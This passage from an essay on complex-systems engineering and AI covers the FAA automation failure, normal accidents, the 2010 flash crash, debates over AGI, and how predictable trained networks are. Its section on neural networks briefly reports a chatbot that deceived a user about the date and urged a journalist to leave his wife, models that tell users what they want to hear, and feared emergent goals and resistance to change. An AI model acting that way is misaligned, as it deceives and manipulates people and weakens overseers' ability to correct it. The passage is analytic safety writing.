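The project's tests illustrate step 2 more directly, because success on part of the system was little evidence that the whole was ready. In one trial, IBM had to run the new workstation software on 62 consoles for 25 hours, and it ran for 49 hours. But the contract required the software to run continuously on 210 consoles, and Li reports that IBM still had almost 2,100 open trouble reports in March 1994.

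### Smaller projects or competing variants

Bar-Yam (2003), in *When systems engineering fails*, argues that engineers can keep the conventional method for projects that are not too complex, but recommends complex systems engineering for the rest. In this approach, several groups quickly develop competing variants and test them in the field. Covert and Sherman's class slides, *Complex Systems Engineering*, compare this approach with evolution because many versions exist at once, change in parallel, and improve through direct feedback from use. In air traffic control, the old system would keep running beside the new one.

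Events after 1994 give some support to the first remedy. The FAA redesigned the workstations for high-altitude control centres to resemble the old ones more closely, and in March 1998 Dillingham found that project on schedule and within budget. The replacement system for facilities that handle traffic near airports did worse. Its software had grown 50 per cent beyond the original estimate, and a delay of at least six months was likely. When controllers reviewed the equipment, they raised 98 concerns, including a menu that covered aircraft positions. A smaller project therefore did not guarantee success, and some faults were found only when controllers saw the equipment.

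The second remedy is harder to judge, because the FAA never tested competing variants in the field. It spent about $700 million, according to Li, on a four-year design competition between IBM and Hughes Aircraft, but then chose IBM alone to develop and produce the system. The delays later forced it to spend about $655 million on four interim projects to maintain and improve the old equipment. Some gradual replacement therefore happened anyway, but as a response to failure rather than a test of Bar-Yam's method.

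Bar-Yam's method also fits awkwardly with the case for studying AI systems before deployment. He accepts something like step 2, but his remedy is to learn from use. Learning from use is reasonable when the old system can take over and each failure does limited damage, but less reasonable when a variant could do irreversible harm on its first trial, as step 5 describes. Whether staged release of AI models can avoid this problem depends on how well developers can contain the early stages.

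### Bugs, emergent misbehaviour and systems without an owner

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul proposed that researchers study unwanted emergent behaviour in software as a subject of its own. He expected it to become more common as software became more complex, connected and widespread. He wanted researchers to classify such failures and their causes, and to develop methods to detect, predict, reduce and test for them.

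One of his examples is the Ethernet capture effect. In older versions of Ethernet, a standard for connecting computers, the computers shared a single cable. If two sent data at the same moment, each waited a random time before trying again, and the waits tended to grow longer with repeated collisions. A computer that got through reset its count of collisions while the other kept its longer waits, so the one that had just succeeded was likely to succeed again and could keep the cable almost to itself for a while. Both computers followed the standard exactly, and the unfairness came from how its retry rule worked when they shared a cable.

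Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, a student's comments for a seminar at Brown University, doubts that this is a separate kind of failure. He points out that ants and drivers act without an overview, but software generally has an author who can see the whole. In his view, a program that does something its author failed to foresee is just buggy. He also notes that Mogul relies on anecdotes rather than experiments.

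Gomez is probably right that many emergent failures turn into ordinary bugs once someone explains them. Once engineers understand the capture effect, they can test for it or change the rule. But checking parts separately is still not enough, because testing one computer on its own would not have revealed the effect.

His argument also assumes that one author sees the whole system, but many large systems have no such author. *Engineering complex systems* observes that engineers may have developed the components of networks such as the Internet, but "did not plan their connection". Sommerville and colleagues use the term "coalition of systems" for independently owned systems that work together out of mutual interest. Its members may be competitors, and any of them can change its software without telling the others. Nobody has the authority to specify the whole coalition, so there is no complete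 specification to test it against.

Alderson and Doyle (2010) judge that engineers are much better at producing and deploying networked devices than at predicting or controlling what those devices do together. Engineers' tools can hide this gap. Alderson and Doyle warn that simulation and rapid prototyping make it fairly easy to demonstrate almost anything if the conditions are idealised enough.

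### Gall's rule

In *Systemantics*, his 1970s book on why systems fail, the American paediatrician John Gall proposed as a rule of thumb that a complex system that works has always grown out of a simple system that worked. He claimed that a complex system designed from scratch never works and cannot be patched into working.

Herbert Simon's parable of the watchmakers suggests a reason. Hora, one of the watchmakers, succeeds because each of his subassemblies is stable before he adds it to a larger one. Similarly, engineers who extend a working system can compare each new version with the last, and they have fewer places to look when something breaks. The Advanced Automation System was instead an attempt to replace most of the control network and reorganise it at the same time.

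The "always" and "never" in Gall's rule are too strong, because the rule rests on examples. People remember the working systems that grew slowly and forget the small ones that failed as they grew. The rule also describes where working systems come from, which does not imply that a small working system will keep working as it grows.

The distinction matters for safety. A small system may be safe because it lacks some ability or connection that it could gain as it grows. Braess's road network worked well with four roads, but adding a fifth made every driver's trip slower. Carefully growing a small, safe system is still more likely to produce a safe large one than building the large one from scratch, but engineers have to check its safety again at each stage.

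### Normal accidents and designed constraints

The sociologist Charles Perrow took a pessimistic view of complex technology in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He described systems by two properties. Their interactions are complex if parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand. They are tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop or improvise. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small failures will sometimes combine faster than anyone can make sense of them. He called such accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

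On this view, extra safety devices may not help much, because each one adds interactions. A failure in a later FAA system fits his account. According to *Air Traffic Control System Failure & Complex System Testing*, an engineer's blog post, a rare high-altitude flight by a U-2 spy plane coincided with a slowly rising load, and the system and all its backups failed. A backup protects against a broken machine, but it may not help if it runs the same software on the same data.

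Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks Perrow gives up too soon. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. Designers begin with the harm they want to prevent, work out which states of the system could lead to it, and impose constraints that keep the system out of those states. They do not need to foresee every interaction. For instance, a railway signal can prevent two trains from being on the same stretch of track at the same time without anyone forecasting where either train will be that day.

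Perrow and Leveson disagree more about what designers can do than about how accidents happen. Complexity and coupling are partly design choices, so engineers can reduce them. Rushby recommends this, even though he calls his diagnosis "very similar" to Perrow's. He would partition a system so that one part cannot interfere with another's memory or messages, remove unneeded functions, and add monitors that shut down a part when it breaks a requirement. Perrow's position is strongest where designers cannot make such changes without defeating the system's purpose. Leveson's position depends on knowing which states are dangerous and on someone having the power to rule them out.

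### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US stock market provides a test of both views. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes, and around $800 billion of market value disappeared. Shares in some large companies traded for one cent and others for more than $100,000. The market recovered most of the loss within minutes.

Sommerville and colleagues stress that no software bug caused the crash. According to two US regulators, it began when a fund management company sold $4.1 billion of futures contracts, agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. The company's program sold at a pace set by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster.

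This looks like one of Perrow's normal accidents. The programs interacted in ways that none of their owners had foreseen, and they traded too fast for people to step in. Testing one program alone would probably not have revealed the danger, because the harm depended on how the others responded. None of the firms could have tested all the programs together, because they did not have access to one another's.

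But the way the fall ended supports Leveson. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The safeguard needed only a rule for recognising a dangerous price movement and the power to stop the market, not a model of the trading programs.

The pause applied to only one part of a connected market, so many individual shares went on trading at absurd prices after the futures had steadied. Regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares. This answers the doubt about authority in this case, because the regulators could bind firms that had no control over one another. However, they acted only after learning from the crash which constraint was missing.

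### AI as a component

*Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), holds that developers cannot claim confidence in any complex system's safety unless they sufficiently understand its emergent properties. It also accepts that more analysis is always possible and that resources are limited, so engineers must judge when they know enough to act.

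An AI model makes that judgement harder. Rushby says engineers may not know all the requirements they will come to care about, all the behaviours of each component, or all the interactions between components. With a conventional component, they can at least compare its behaviour with a detailed specification. A language model has no such specification, because its developers train it on examples instead of writing out what it should do in each case.

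Engineers can still apply Leveson's approach by constraining what surrounds the model. For example, a shop could give a customer service agent access to only one customer's orders and have a simple conventional program reject any refund above $50. The engineers would then know that the model could not pay out $10,000 in one refund, without having to predict what it might write. They would still have to check that it could not get round the limit by making 200 refunds of $50.

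The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly restricted their agents in a similar way. This is close to Bar-Yam's first remedy, although the firms may have chosen it for reasons such as cost or convenience.

Such limits get harder to apply as firms give agents more freedom. A program can enforce a refund limit because a refund is a number, but no simple program can reliably recognise deception or bad advice. Separating the agents may not be enough either, because components can affect one another through the world outside the software. Rushby gives the example of Concorde, whose tyres and fuel tanks had no software link. In 2000, debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured tank and a fatal crash. Two unconnected trading agents can likewise affect each other through the prices they both read.

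## The complex-systems critique of AI since 2005

Step 3 of the argument is that capable AI systems are complex, so nobody can predict their behaviour from their design. Richard Loosemore began making a version of this claim to AI researchers in 2005, when there were few capable systems to test it on. He worried more that researchers would spend decades on designs that could never become intelligent than that they would lose control of AI. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later argued that no design could succeed. Large neural networks have since cast doubt on both predictions, though they also support part of Loosemore's reasoning.

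### Forerunners

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that AI programs built on logical rules would fail because human thinking mostly does not follow a logical pattern. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, think he was right but note that he argued from Heidegger's philosophy rather than mathematics.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel came closer to Loosemore's starting point. *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel, 1997) continued a theory of the mind as a complex system that he had begun in three earlier books. He later designed AGI systems, so he evidently did not think that the complexity of minds ruled out designing one.

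### From the look of intelligence to its mechanisms

Loosemore (2005) made his case in *The Relevance of Complex Systems* on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman AI. He described systems of many simple units that exchange messages and adapt. Most of them, he wrote, either behave chaotically or freeze. He reserved the word "complex" for the few that settle into orderly patterns that analytic mathematics seems unable to derive from the units' rules. Using the Game of Life as his example, he claimed that nobody will ever find a function that takes the game's rules and returns all its regular forms, such as gliders and glider guns, because no such function exists.

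Loosemore was talking about procedures that derive such patterns, and he cannot have meant to include search. A simple program could run every pattern that fits in an *n*-by-*n* square for *n* generations, list the ones whose shape comes back, and repeat this for larger and larger *n*. Given unlimited time, it would list every oscillator and every pattern that travels like the glider.

Loosemore mainly objected to the way AI designers look at what intelligence seems to do as a whole, such as weighing evidence and drawing conclusions, and then build parts that do the same things on a small scale. He thought they had no reason to expect the parts of a mind to resemble the whole. A designer who used this method to make a glider in Conway's Game of Life would give each cell a rule for moving, but gliders move even though no cell has such a rule.

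In 2005 Loosemore was mainly criticising the Bayesian approach to AI. A Bayesian reasoner gives each belief a probability and revises it by a fixed mathematical rule as evidence comes in. Some researchers hoped to build a general intelligence on such mechanisms. Loosemore expected such a system to run well for a while on knowledge that its programmers had carefully prepared, and then gradually stop working. He compared it to tiling a gently curved floor with flat tiles, which fit well enough in any one spot but not across the whole floor.

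An obvious objection is that some wholes do resemble their parts. A machine that adds long numbers, for example, consists of smaller units that add single digits. In a second post the next day, Loosemore allowed that the Bayesian core of a system might be as predictable as any ordinary program, but he expected complexity to come from everything else the system would need, especially the parts that learn new concepts and connect them to the world. Whenever people put such adaptive mechanisms into a system, he wrote, it becomes chaotic, dead or complex.

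He supported this by arguing that researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems, and that the behaviour of the whole tended to be very different from the mechanisms of the parts. He concluded that an AGI that was Bayesian at both levels would be a "freak". But people who study complexity look for systems that surprise them (Conway picked the rules of Life for that reason), so their examples may be weak evidence about systems that engineers design to be predictable.

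### Yudkowsky's request for one prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the other main party to the SL4 exchange, asked for one example of a technical understanding that came from "chaos theory" and helped people make better-than-random guesses about specific outcomes. Loosemore replied that chaos theory is a different subject with no relevance to AI.

Yudkowsky also offered to bet that if Loosemore named three subtle features of real-world intelligence, he could explain how a Bayesian system with infinite computing power could produce them. Loosemore said that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same offer. They explained the motions of the planets by circles that turn on other circles, called epicycles, and could have matched any observation by adding enough of them, but they would still have been wrong about what moves the planets.

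Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler, and that Bayesian probability corresponds to the ellipses. A real program might have to use approximations that need less computation, just as an astronomer with a slow computer might use epicycles to approximate an ellipse, but the designer should still know what the program is approximating.

Loosemore had the better argument about the bet. He was talking about systems that someone could actually build, and he explained that he had never claimed there was a task an infinitely powerful Bayesian system could not do. What an infinite computer could do is a poor guide to what buildable systems can do.

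Yudkowsky's request for a prediction was fairer, and Loosemore never met it. If the study of many complex systems supports conclusions about AI, it ought to help someone predict something. Israeli and Goldenfeld had published exact predictions about cellular automata the year before, and these might have satisfied the request as Yudkowsky first put it. But Yudkowsky soon asked for an equation that applied to minds, and Loosemore objected that he had missed the point. Loosemore thought his argument was about the whole approach, and that no single equation could settle it. His position was coherent, but it gave readers nothing they could check.

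### Guarantees and goals

Yudkowsky wanted to build a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would reliably stay good for people. He accepted that engineers sometimes build things without understanding them, but he had given up that approach for AI because of the danger. Loosemore told him that his methods could not provide an absolute guarantee of Friendliness. If working AGI systems are complex, nobody can derive their behaviour or, therefore, guarantee it. Loosemore added that weaker signs of Friendliness were "a different matter".

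Michael Wilson, who was working on the same problem as Yudkowsky, replied two weeks later in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* (2005). Wilson agreed that it would be hopeless to predict everything an AGI does or thinks, but he wanted to guarantee only that the system's goals would stay within certain bounds. He accepted any amount of emergence within those bounds. He planned to restrict how components could interact, so that any combination of rational components would also be rational. The system's goals could then be predictable even if other aspects of it were complex.

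Wilson was right that complexity does not rule out guarantees in general. The pattern 01010 never appears under Rule 110 after the first row, even though the rule can run any program. Loosemore would have needed to show that an AI's goals are among the things nobody can derive. He did not, though Wilson did not show that they could be derived either. Wilson said that a verifiable design looked probable if computing power were unlimited, and that he was still looking for one that would run on real computers. His method also required engineers to build in the goals and the limits on interaction from the start. He wrote that October that AGIs open to formal proof would resemble software more than living things.

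Wilson also thought it "entirely possible" to build an AI by emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, and this claim has held up. He objected that the result would probably be hostile to human goals. Loosemore and Wilson therefore agreed that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of such a system. Loosemore saw this as a reason to stop looking for guarantees, while Wilson saw it as a reason not to build the system.

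### The concept-builder example

Loosemore published his argument in 2007 as *Complex Systems, Artificial Intelligence and Theoretical Psychology*, in the proceedings of an AGI workshop. He called the lack of a way to derive global behaviour from local rules the global-local disconnect. By 2008 he was using an invented mind to illustrate the "complex systems problem", which is that researchers cannot reach intelligence by their usual methods if it depends on complexity.

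Suppose evolution had built minds out of "concept-builder" units that spent most of their energy fighting each other, but occasionally fell asleep, produced new units, or became obsessed with what a few other units were doing. An observer would still notice a good deal of order. Some units would seem to stand for concepts such as "chair" or "upside-down", and the birth of a new unit would look like two concepts combining into a third.

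An engineer who saw this might try to build a tidier version by giving every unit a precise meaning, writing a precise rule for forming new ones, and leaving out the fighting as noise. In Loosemore's story, her version fails because the original worked only through the balance among the fighting units. He thought real minds could be more orderly than this. Perhaps 99 per cent of the mechanism would make sense, but a mind might still not work without the 1 per cent that seemed to serve no purpose.

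He thought that a researcher in this position had the following choices:

- Build the tidy version and hope that it works.
- Build the tidy version, then search for whatever is missing.
- Copy the human mind as closely as possible, then adjust the remaining details.

If intelligence did depend on such a mechanism, hoping would never work. Searching might take about as long as evolution had, because there would be "no relationship at all" between what a missing mechanism does for the system and what it looks like. A researcher would have to go through all possible mechanisms, any of which might be right. Loosemore therefore favoured copying, since evolution had already done most of the searching.

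Wilson objected to copying the brain in 2005. He agreed that it is a complex system, but called it a horrible mess and thought that an AI built on its pattern would probably not be Friendly. In response to the 2008 example, another list member said that people have tools and knowledge that evolution lacked, so they could narrow down the trial and error.

That last reply addresses the weakest point in the example, which is that Loosemore's argument requires a blind search. If a nearly right design performs nearly as well as the right one, a researcher can tell when she is getting closer and does not need to go through the whole catalogue. Loosemore offered no evidence that minds are systems in which nearly right designs perform no better than random ones. Evolution suggests otherwise, since it works by keeping small improvements.

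### Four features and the systems that have them

In April 2008 Loosemore tried to say which systems have the problem. He named four features of the way a system's components work:

- *Memory:* a component uses stored information about what it was doing earlier.
- *Development:* a component changes its character over time, for instance by adapting.
- *Identity:* the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on what type they are.
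- *Nonlinearity:* the functions that describe the behaviour are deeply nonlinear, meaning that effects are far from proportional to their causes.

He said that these four were "enough". Nobody understood any natural or engineered system whose components interacted in all four ways, and no engineer had ever tried to make one conform to an overall behaviour chosen in advance.

Ed Porter, another member of the AGI mailing list, was sure this was false. Many AI programs record past episodes, adapt, treat individuals differently and make nonlinear decisions. He believed some programs with all four features had worked much as their designers planned, although he could not name one offhand.

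Loosemore answered that he had never said narrow AI, meaning systems for limited tasks, could not work. He reasoned that Porter's examples must be narrow AI, because nobody had yet delivered a fully functioning AGI. He claimed that nobody could extend such systems into one. He said their builders had hidden the effects of complexity by "mollycoddling" them, which meant running them for short periods, keeping them out of general environments, and supplying the meanings of their symbols. Once a system had to operate on its own for a lifetime, he argued, complexity would dominate its behaviour.

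Porter thought that Soar and LIDA, two programs meant to model general thinking, could count as AGIs. He also pointed to Google's search system, which he called "the Googleplex". It had adapted its indexes for about a decade to more information than many AGIs might encounter in their lifetimes, and it had stayed remarkably stable.

Loosemore's answer saved his claim by narrowing it considerably. He had first written that the four features were enough, without any condition about size or freedom. Porter could fairly ask how large a system had to be, or how much of each feature it needed, before design became impossible. Loosemore gave no figure, so he could attribute any success to mollycoddling and any failure to complexity. He had also conceded elsewhere that no fixed set of features always produces complexity.

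The idea of mollycoddling still had some merit. Google's engineers could watch their system and correct it, so they were partly responsible for its stability, and it might have behaved differently with nobody in charge. Porter agreed that, apart from the hardware and programming tools, the one really big problem was getting a very large AI to work together automatically. As part of his narrower claim, Loosemore also predicted that AI systems would fail as their builders gave them more general tasks and more freedom, which people could eventually check.

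### Deciding without knowing the risk

In a postscript to his posts of the previous year, Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, admitted that a full Bayesian AGI might turn out not to be complex, though he thought the signs that it would be were overwhelming. In 2008 he put the whole case in terms of risk. He argued that nobody would ever be able to measure the chance that the complex systems problem was real, so researchers had to choose their methods without knowing it. Because the consequences of ignoring a real problem would be so serious, they should assume it was real.

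He also argued that fifty years of disappointment in AI were what one would expect if he was right. But one would expect the same if AI was simply difficult, or if computers were still too slow, so this history did little to favour his explanation over the others. He also said that researchers would never find clear evidence of the problem, because they could always tell themselves that they had not yet done enough work. That may be true, but it would also make it hard for him to persuade them with evidence.

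Loosemore's argument for assuming the worst when we are ignorant also supports caution over releasing a system better than it supports giving up a line of research. A field that picks the wrong research method loses time and money, but it can change course, and different groups can try different methods at once. A developer who releases a dangerous system may cause the serious or irreversible harm that step 5 of the argument concerns.

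### Experiment on many candidate mechanisms

Loosemore insisted that people could build an AGI. His remedy, which he called theoretical psychology in the 2007 paper, was for researchers to propose many candidate mechanisms, build systems from them, and test systematically how each set affects the behaviour of the whole system, rather than try to deduce the right mechanisms. He claimed that the few attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results.

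In *The Complex Cognitive Systems Manifesto*, Loosemore (2013) developed this into a method for studying the human mind, which he now called "almost certainly a partial complex system". Psychologists usually look for the best model of each mental ability separately. Loosemore argued that such models would never fit together into one theory. He wanted researchers to build "generators" instead, each with adjustable parameters that yield a large set of models, and to look for combinations that work together. His own framework was a general form of connectionism, which explains thinking through networks of simple units. He added that the work would need a new class of software tools.

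Loosemore wanted these experiments to find a design that works, while safety tests before deployment are meant to find out what a working design will do. But both depend on the claim that people cannot infer a system's behaviour from its parts, so they have to build the whole system and watch it. His method would also have taught researchers a good deal about how mechanisms relate to behaviour before anyone had a finished product.

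### Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible

Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Smith, a philosopher, also start from complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They argue that nobody can use those laws to predict what it does, and that this makes AGI impossible. Their argument goes as follows:

1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
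2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate them in software, and an AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. It is also very strong, because Landgrebe and Smith mean that machines will never have general intelligence, not even that of a crow. They distinguish between what is impossible with today's technology, what is physically impossible, and what is mathematically impossible. They mainly claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, like an algorithm that determines for every program whether it will halt.

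William Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, answered them point by point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He grants that the brain may be a complex system, but denies that AGI researchers need to emulate it. They want a machine that can do what people do, even if it does so differently. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

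Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI and reject them. They argue that a useful AGI would have to cope with the same world humans do, and because that world is full of complex systems, the modelling problem would return. Rapaport replies that people cope with this world using incomplete knowledge and inexact predictions. He thinks a partial model may even be necessary, because an agent that attended to everything could never act.

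The main disagreement is over Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system accurately enough for engineers to rely on the model. They say that complex systems do not meet the conditions that existing kinds of model require. For instance, averaging over time and space loses essential information about such a system, and its next state may depend on much more than the last step or two. They think even an approximate model would fail, because its results would drift away from reality exponentially fast.

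Rapaport objects that this shows only what people cannot do with current mathematics. A claim of mathematical impossibility needs a proof like the one for the halting problem, and Landgrebe and Smith offer none. They often write of "existing" or "known" methods, which leaves room for new ones. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance, which Rapaport calls an appeal to authority. He also points out that a textbook they rely on heavily, by Stefan Thurner and colleagues, rejects the idea that complex systems are beyond understanding.

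Exponential drift is also a weaker objection than it seems, because it prevents people from predicting what one particular brain will do, and an AGI doesn't require such predictions. A weather model diverges from the actual weather within a few weeks but still produces realistic weather. Similarly, a model of someone's brain might soon think different thoughts from the original and still be just as clever.

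Rapaport's reply defeats the claim that AGI is impossible, though it does not show that AGI is possible. He also questions the reassurance in Landgrebe and Smith's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They think a machine would fail to respond properly to an urgent cry for help, but he remarks that a machine that failed in this way might still "rule the world", so a system can be dangerous without matching people in every respect.

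Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the same core argument in a revised and expanded second edition. According to its publicity, they now show that their arguments already apply to large language models such as ChatGPT.

### Training as a search

Both critiques assume that the builders of an AI must know in advance which mechanisms will produce the behaviour they want. Training a neural network doesn't require this knowledge. The builders choose the network's general form, but not the values of its parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. They also choose how to score the difference between the network's outputs and the ones they want. A program then adjusts the parameters to improve the score.

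A toy network with one parameter, *w*, shows how. Its output is *w* times its input, and its builders want an output of 6 when the input is 2. They score it by the square of the difference, so the error is (2*w* − 6)². The slope of the error, which is how fast the error changes as *w* rises, is 8*w* − 24. In each round the program subtracts a tenth of the slope from *w*:

| Round | *w* | Output for input 2 | Error | Slope |
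|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 16 | −16 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 0.64 | −3.2 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 5.84 | 0.0256 | −0.64 |

This example doesn't need a search, because dividing 6 by 2 gives the answer. But a large language model has billions of parameters, and no one knows a formula for the values that would produce the wanted behaviour. The slopes are still easy to compute, because an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network and finds the slope for every parameter in one pass. The program then changes all the parameters slightly, tries new examples and repeats this a huge number of times.

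Landgrebe and Smith knew about this method, and described neural networks as mathematical models that an optimisation algorithm produces from data, but they did not think it could go far enough. According to Rapaport, they wrote in the first edition that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network that would respond appropriately in any given conversation. He replied in 2024 that ChatGPT arguably did so, although he agreed that it did not understand what it was saying. Understanding is a separate question from giving appropriate answers, and their prediction about the answers looks wrong. Their larger claim, that no machine will match people in general, is harder to settle, because people still disagree about whether any system has done so. But the case for it has weakened, since engineers got this far without the predictive model of the brain that the argument requires.

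The result is more mixed for Loosemore. He was right that designers had no good reason to make the parts of a mind resemble the whole. A language model can argue and weigh evidence, but its individual units mostly multiply and add numbers, and nobody deduced its parameter values from a theory of reasoning. Researchers found many of the network designs that work well by trial and error, which is close to what he recommended. A network with adjustable parameters fits his description of a generator that yields a large set of models, and it belongs to the connectionist family he favoured.

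Loosemore was wrong about how hard the search would be. He expected it to take something like the effort of evolution unless researchers stayed close to the human mind. But small changes to a network's parameters usually make small changes to its score, so a program can follow the slopes towards a better one. Loosemore could have considered this, because he cited the 1986 paper that made backpropagation, a method for computing these slopes, widely known. His prediction that people could not extend narrow systems also held up poorly. Networks became much more general as researchers made them larger and trained them on more varied data. An agent that runs on a language model arguably has all four of the features he named, if one counts the changes to its parameters during training as development, and such agents do a good deal of useful work.

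This does not affect Loosemore's claim that capable AI would be complex. In 2005 he challenged his opponents to show him a system that forms new, more abstract concepts far from its original programming, without any code that would make it liable to become complex. Language models seem to form such concepts, but they do so through the kind of adaptive mechanism that he thought would lead to complexity. They are also closer to the AI achieved by brute force that Wilson warned against than to the verifiable design Wilson hoped for.

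Training also omits the experiments meant to teach researchers how mechanisms relate to behaviour, which are the part of Loosemore's remedy that matters most for safety. It finds parameters that score well but does not explain why they do, and a good score does not settle how the network will behave on inputs that the score did not cover. Suppose the toy network had a second parameter, *v*, and its output was *w* times the input plus *v* times the square of the input. Its builders could get the 6 they wanted for an input of 2 with *w* = 3 and *v* = 0, or with *w* = 1 and *v* = 1, but for an input of 10 the first pair gives 30 and the second gives 110.

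## How far the behaviour of a trained network can be predicted

Single trained models offer a test of step 3, the claim that capable AI systems are complex. It is easy to work out what a network with two parameters will do, but a large language model has billions. Researchers have spent years trying to predict how such models will behave, and have predicted average performance much better than particular abilities. They also failed to foresee at least one serious fault.

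### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that neural networks are complex adaptive systems. He used the term for systems whose components adapt to their environment and change together over time. In a neural network, those components are the layers and weights. He compared networks with ecosystems, traffic and financial markets, where attempts at control often go wrong. For instance, if a park brings in a predator to reduce an invasive species, the predator may also eat native species.

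Steinhardt traced these difficulties to feedback, which can make a system resist a change or overreact to it, and to emergence, which stops people tracing a failure to one component. He pointed out that neural networks often learn the same function several times, which makes them harder to analyse. They also behave in new ways as they get larger. Researchers found some of these behaviours, such as telling users what they want to hear, only by running large automated tests.

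He was especially worried about goals that nobody had chosen. An ant colony gathers food and defends its nest even though each ant follows simple rules, and he thought a network might likewise develop goals that none of its components has. His early example was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that tried to convince a user that the year was 2022 and to persuade a journalist to leave his wife.

Unlike ants and firms, an artificial neuron does not adapt by itself and only does arithmetic. Steinhardt said that groups of neurons might still come to act like agents inside a network. He compared them to a compulsion in a human brain, which can persist because the patient keeps finding reasons to give in to it. He also noted that a network in use is part of a larger system of users, companies and other software, which do adapt. When developers add a safeguard, some users look for prompts that get round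 it.

The point about users is sound, but it concerns adaptation in the network's surroundings rather than in the network itself. The point about groups of neurons rests on an analogy, since Steinhardt named no such group in a real network. He acknowledged that emergent goals and resistance to change were not yet common in neural networks, though he expected them to appear.

One reader objected that the thesis was partly circular. If "complex" means, in part, "hard to understand", the claim that complex systems are hard to control adds little. Simon's description of complexity is open to the same objection, because it mentions how hard it is to infer the whole from the parts. Defining complex systems only by their many parts and feedback loops would avoid the circularity. Neural networks would then easily qualify, but it would no longer follow that they are hard to predict. Either way, we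 have to check how accurate people's predictions about networks are.

The same reader complained that Steinhardt's examples mostly describe a single attempt at control. A central bank that cuts interest rates and causes a bubble can learn from the result, and may do quite well after several attempts. Developers similarly retrain a model when they find a fault. The objection holds where people notice faults quickly and can tolerate them, but it doesn't apply to the irreversible harms in step 5.

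Another reader hoped that researchers might find separate modules inside a network, test each one, and then apply Leveson's method of designed constraints. The reader admitted that this would require a far better understanding of networks than anyone had.

### Scaling laws

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100 per cent and about 1 if it was 37 per cent. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text, and training gradually reduces this average.

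Scaling laws describe how the average loss falls as developers use larger models, more data or more computing. For model size, the simplest version is a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*c*/*N*)ᵃ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, and researchers choose the constants *c* and *a* to fit the results of small models. If *a* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by about 0.79. A model family with a loss of 2.00 at one billion parameters would reach 1.59 at ten billion and 1.26 at a hundred billion. Researchers usually add a constant to the formula, because no model could predict text perfectly.

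Scaling laws are one of the best examples of successful coarse-graining in AI. They ignore individual weights, yet *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers have found them to hold across more than seven orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before training it.

A developer cannot tell from a forecast of a model's average loss which tasks the model will master. Suppose a skill helps to predict only one token in ten thousand. If learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0, the average falls by 0.0005, too little to notice on the loss curve. The curve would also look the same whether the skill was adding numbers or finding security holes in software.

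### Emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues cite three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent.

Some of these jumps surprised the developers. Given one worked example, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or the way they had trained it. But Google later got above-chance results from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, without the architectural changes OpenAI had proposed.

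Wei and colleagues expected better training data to let smaller models acquire some of the same abilities, and they did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. They also warned that an all-or-nothing score might hide gradual improvement. On six tasks where small models scored about as well as chance, the loss on the correct answers was already falling as model size increased.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring was the main explanation. Suppose that a task requires ten tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then *p*¹⁰:

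| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

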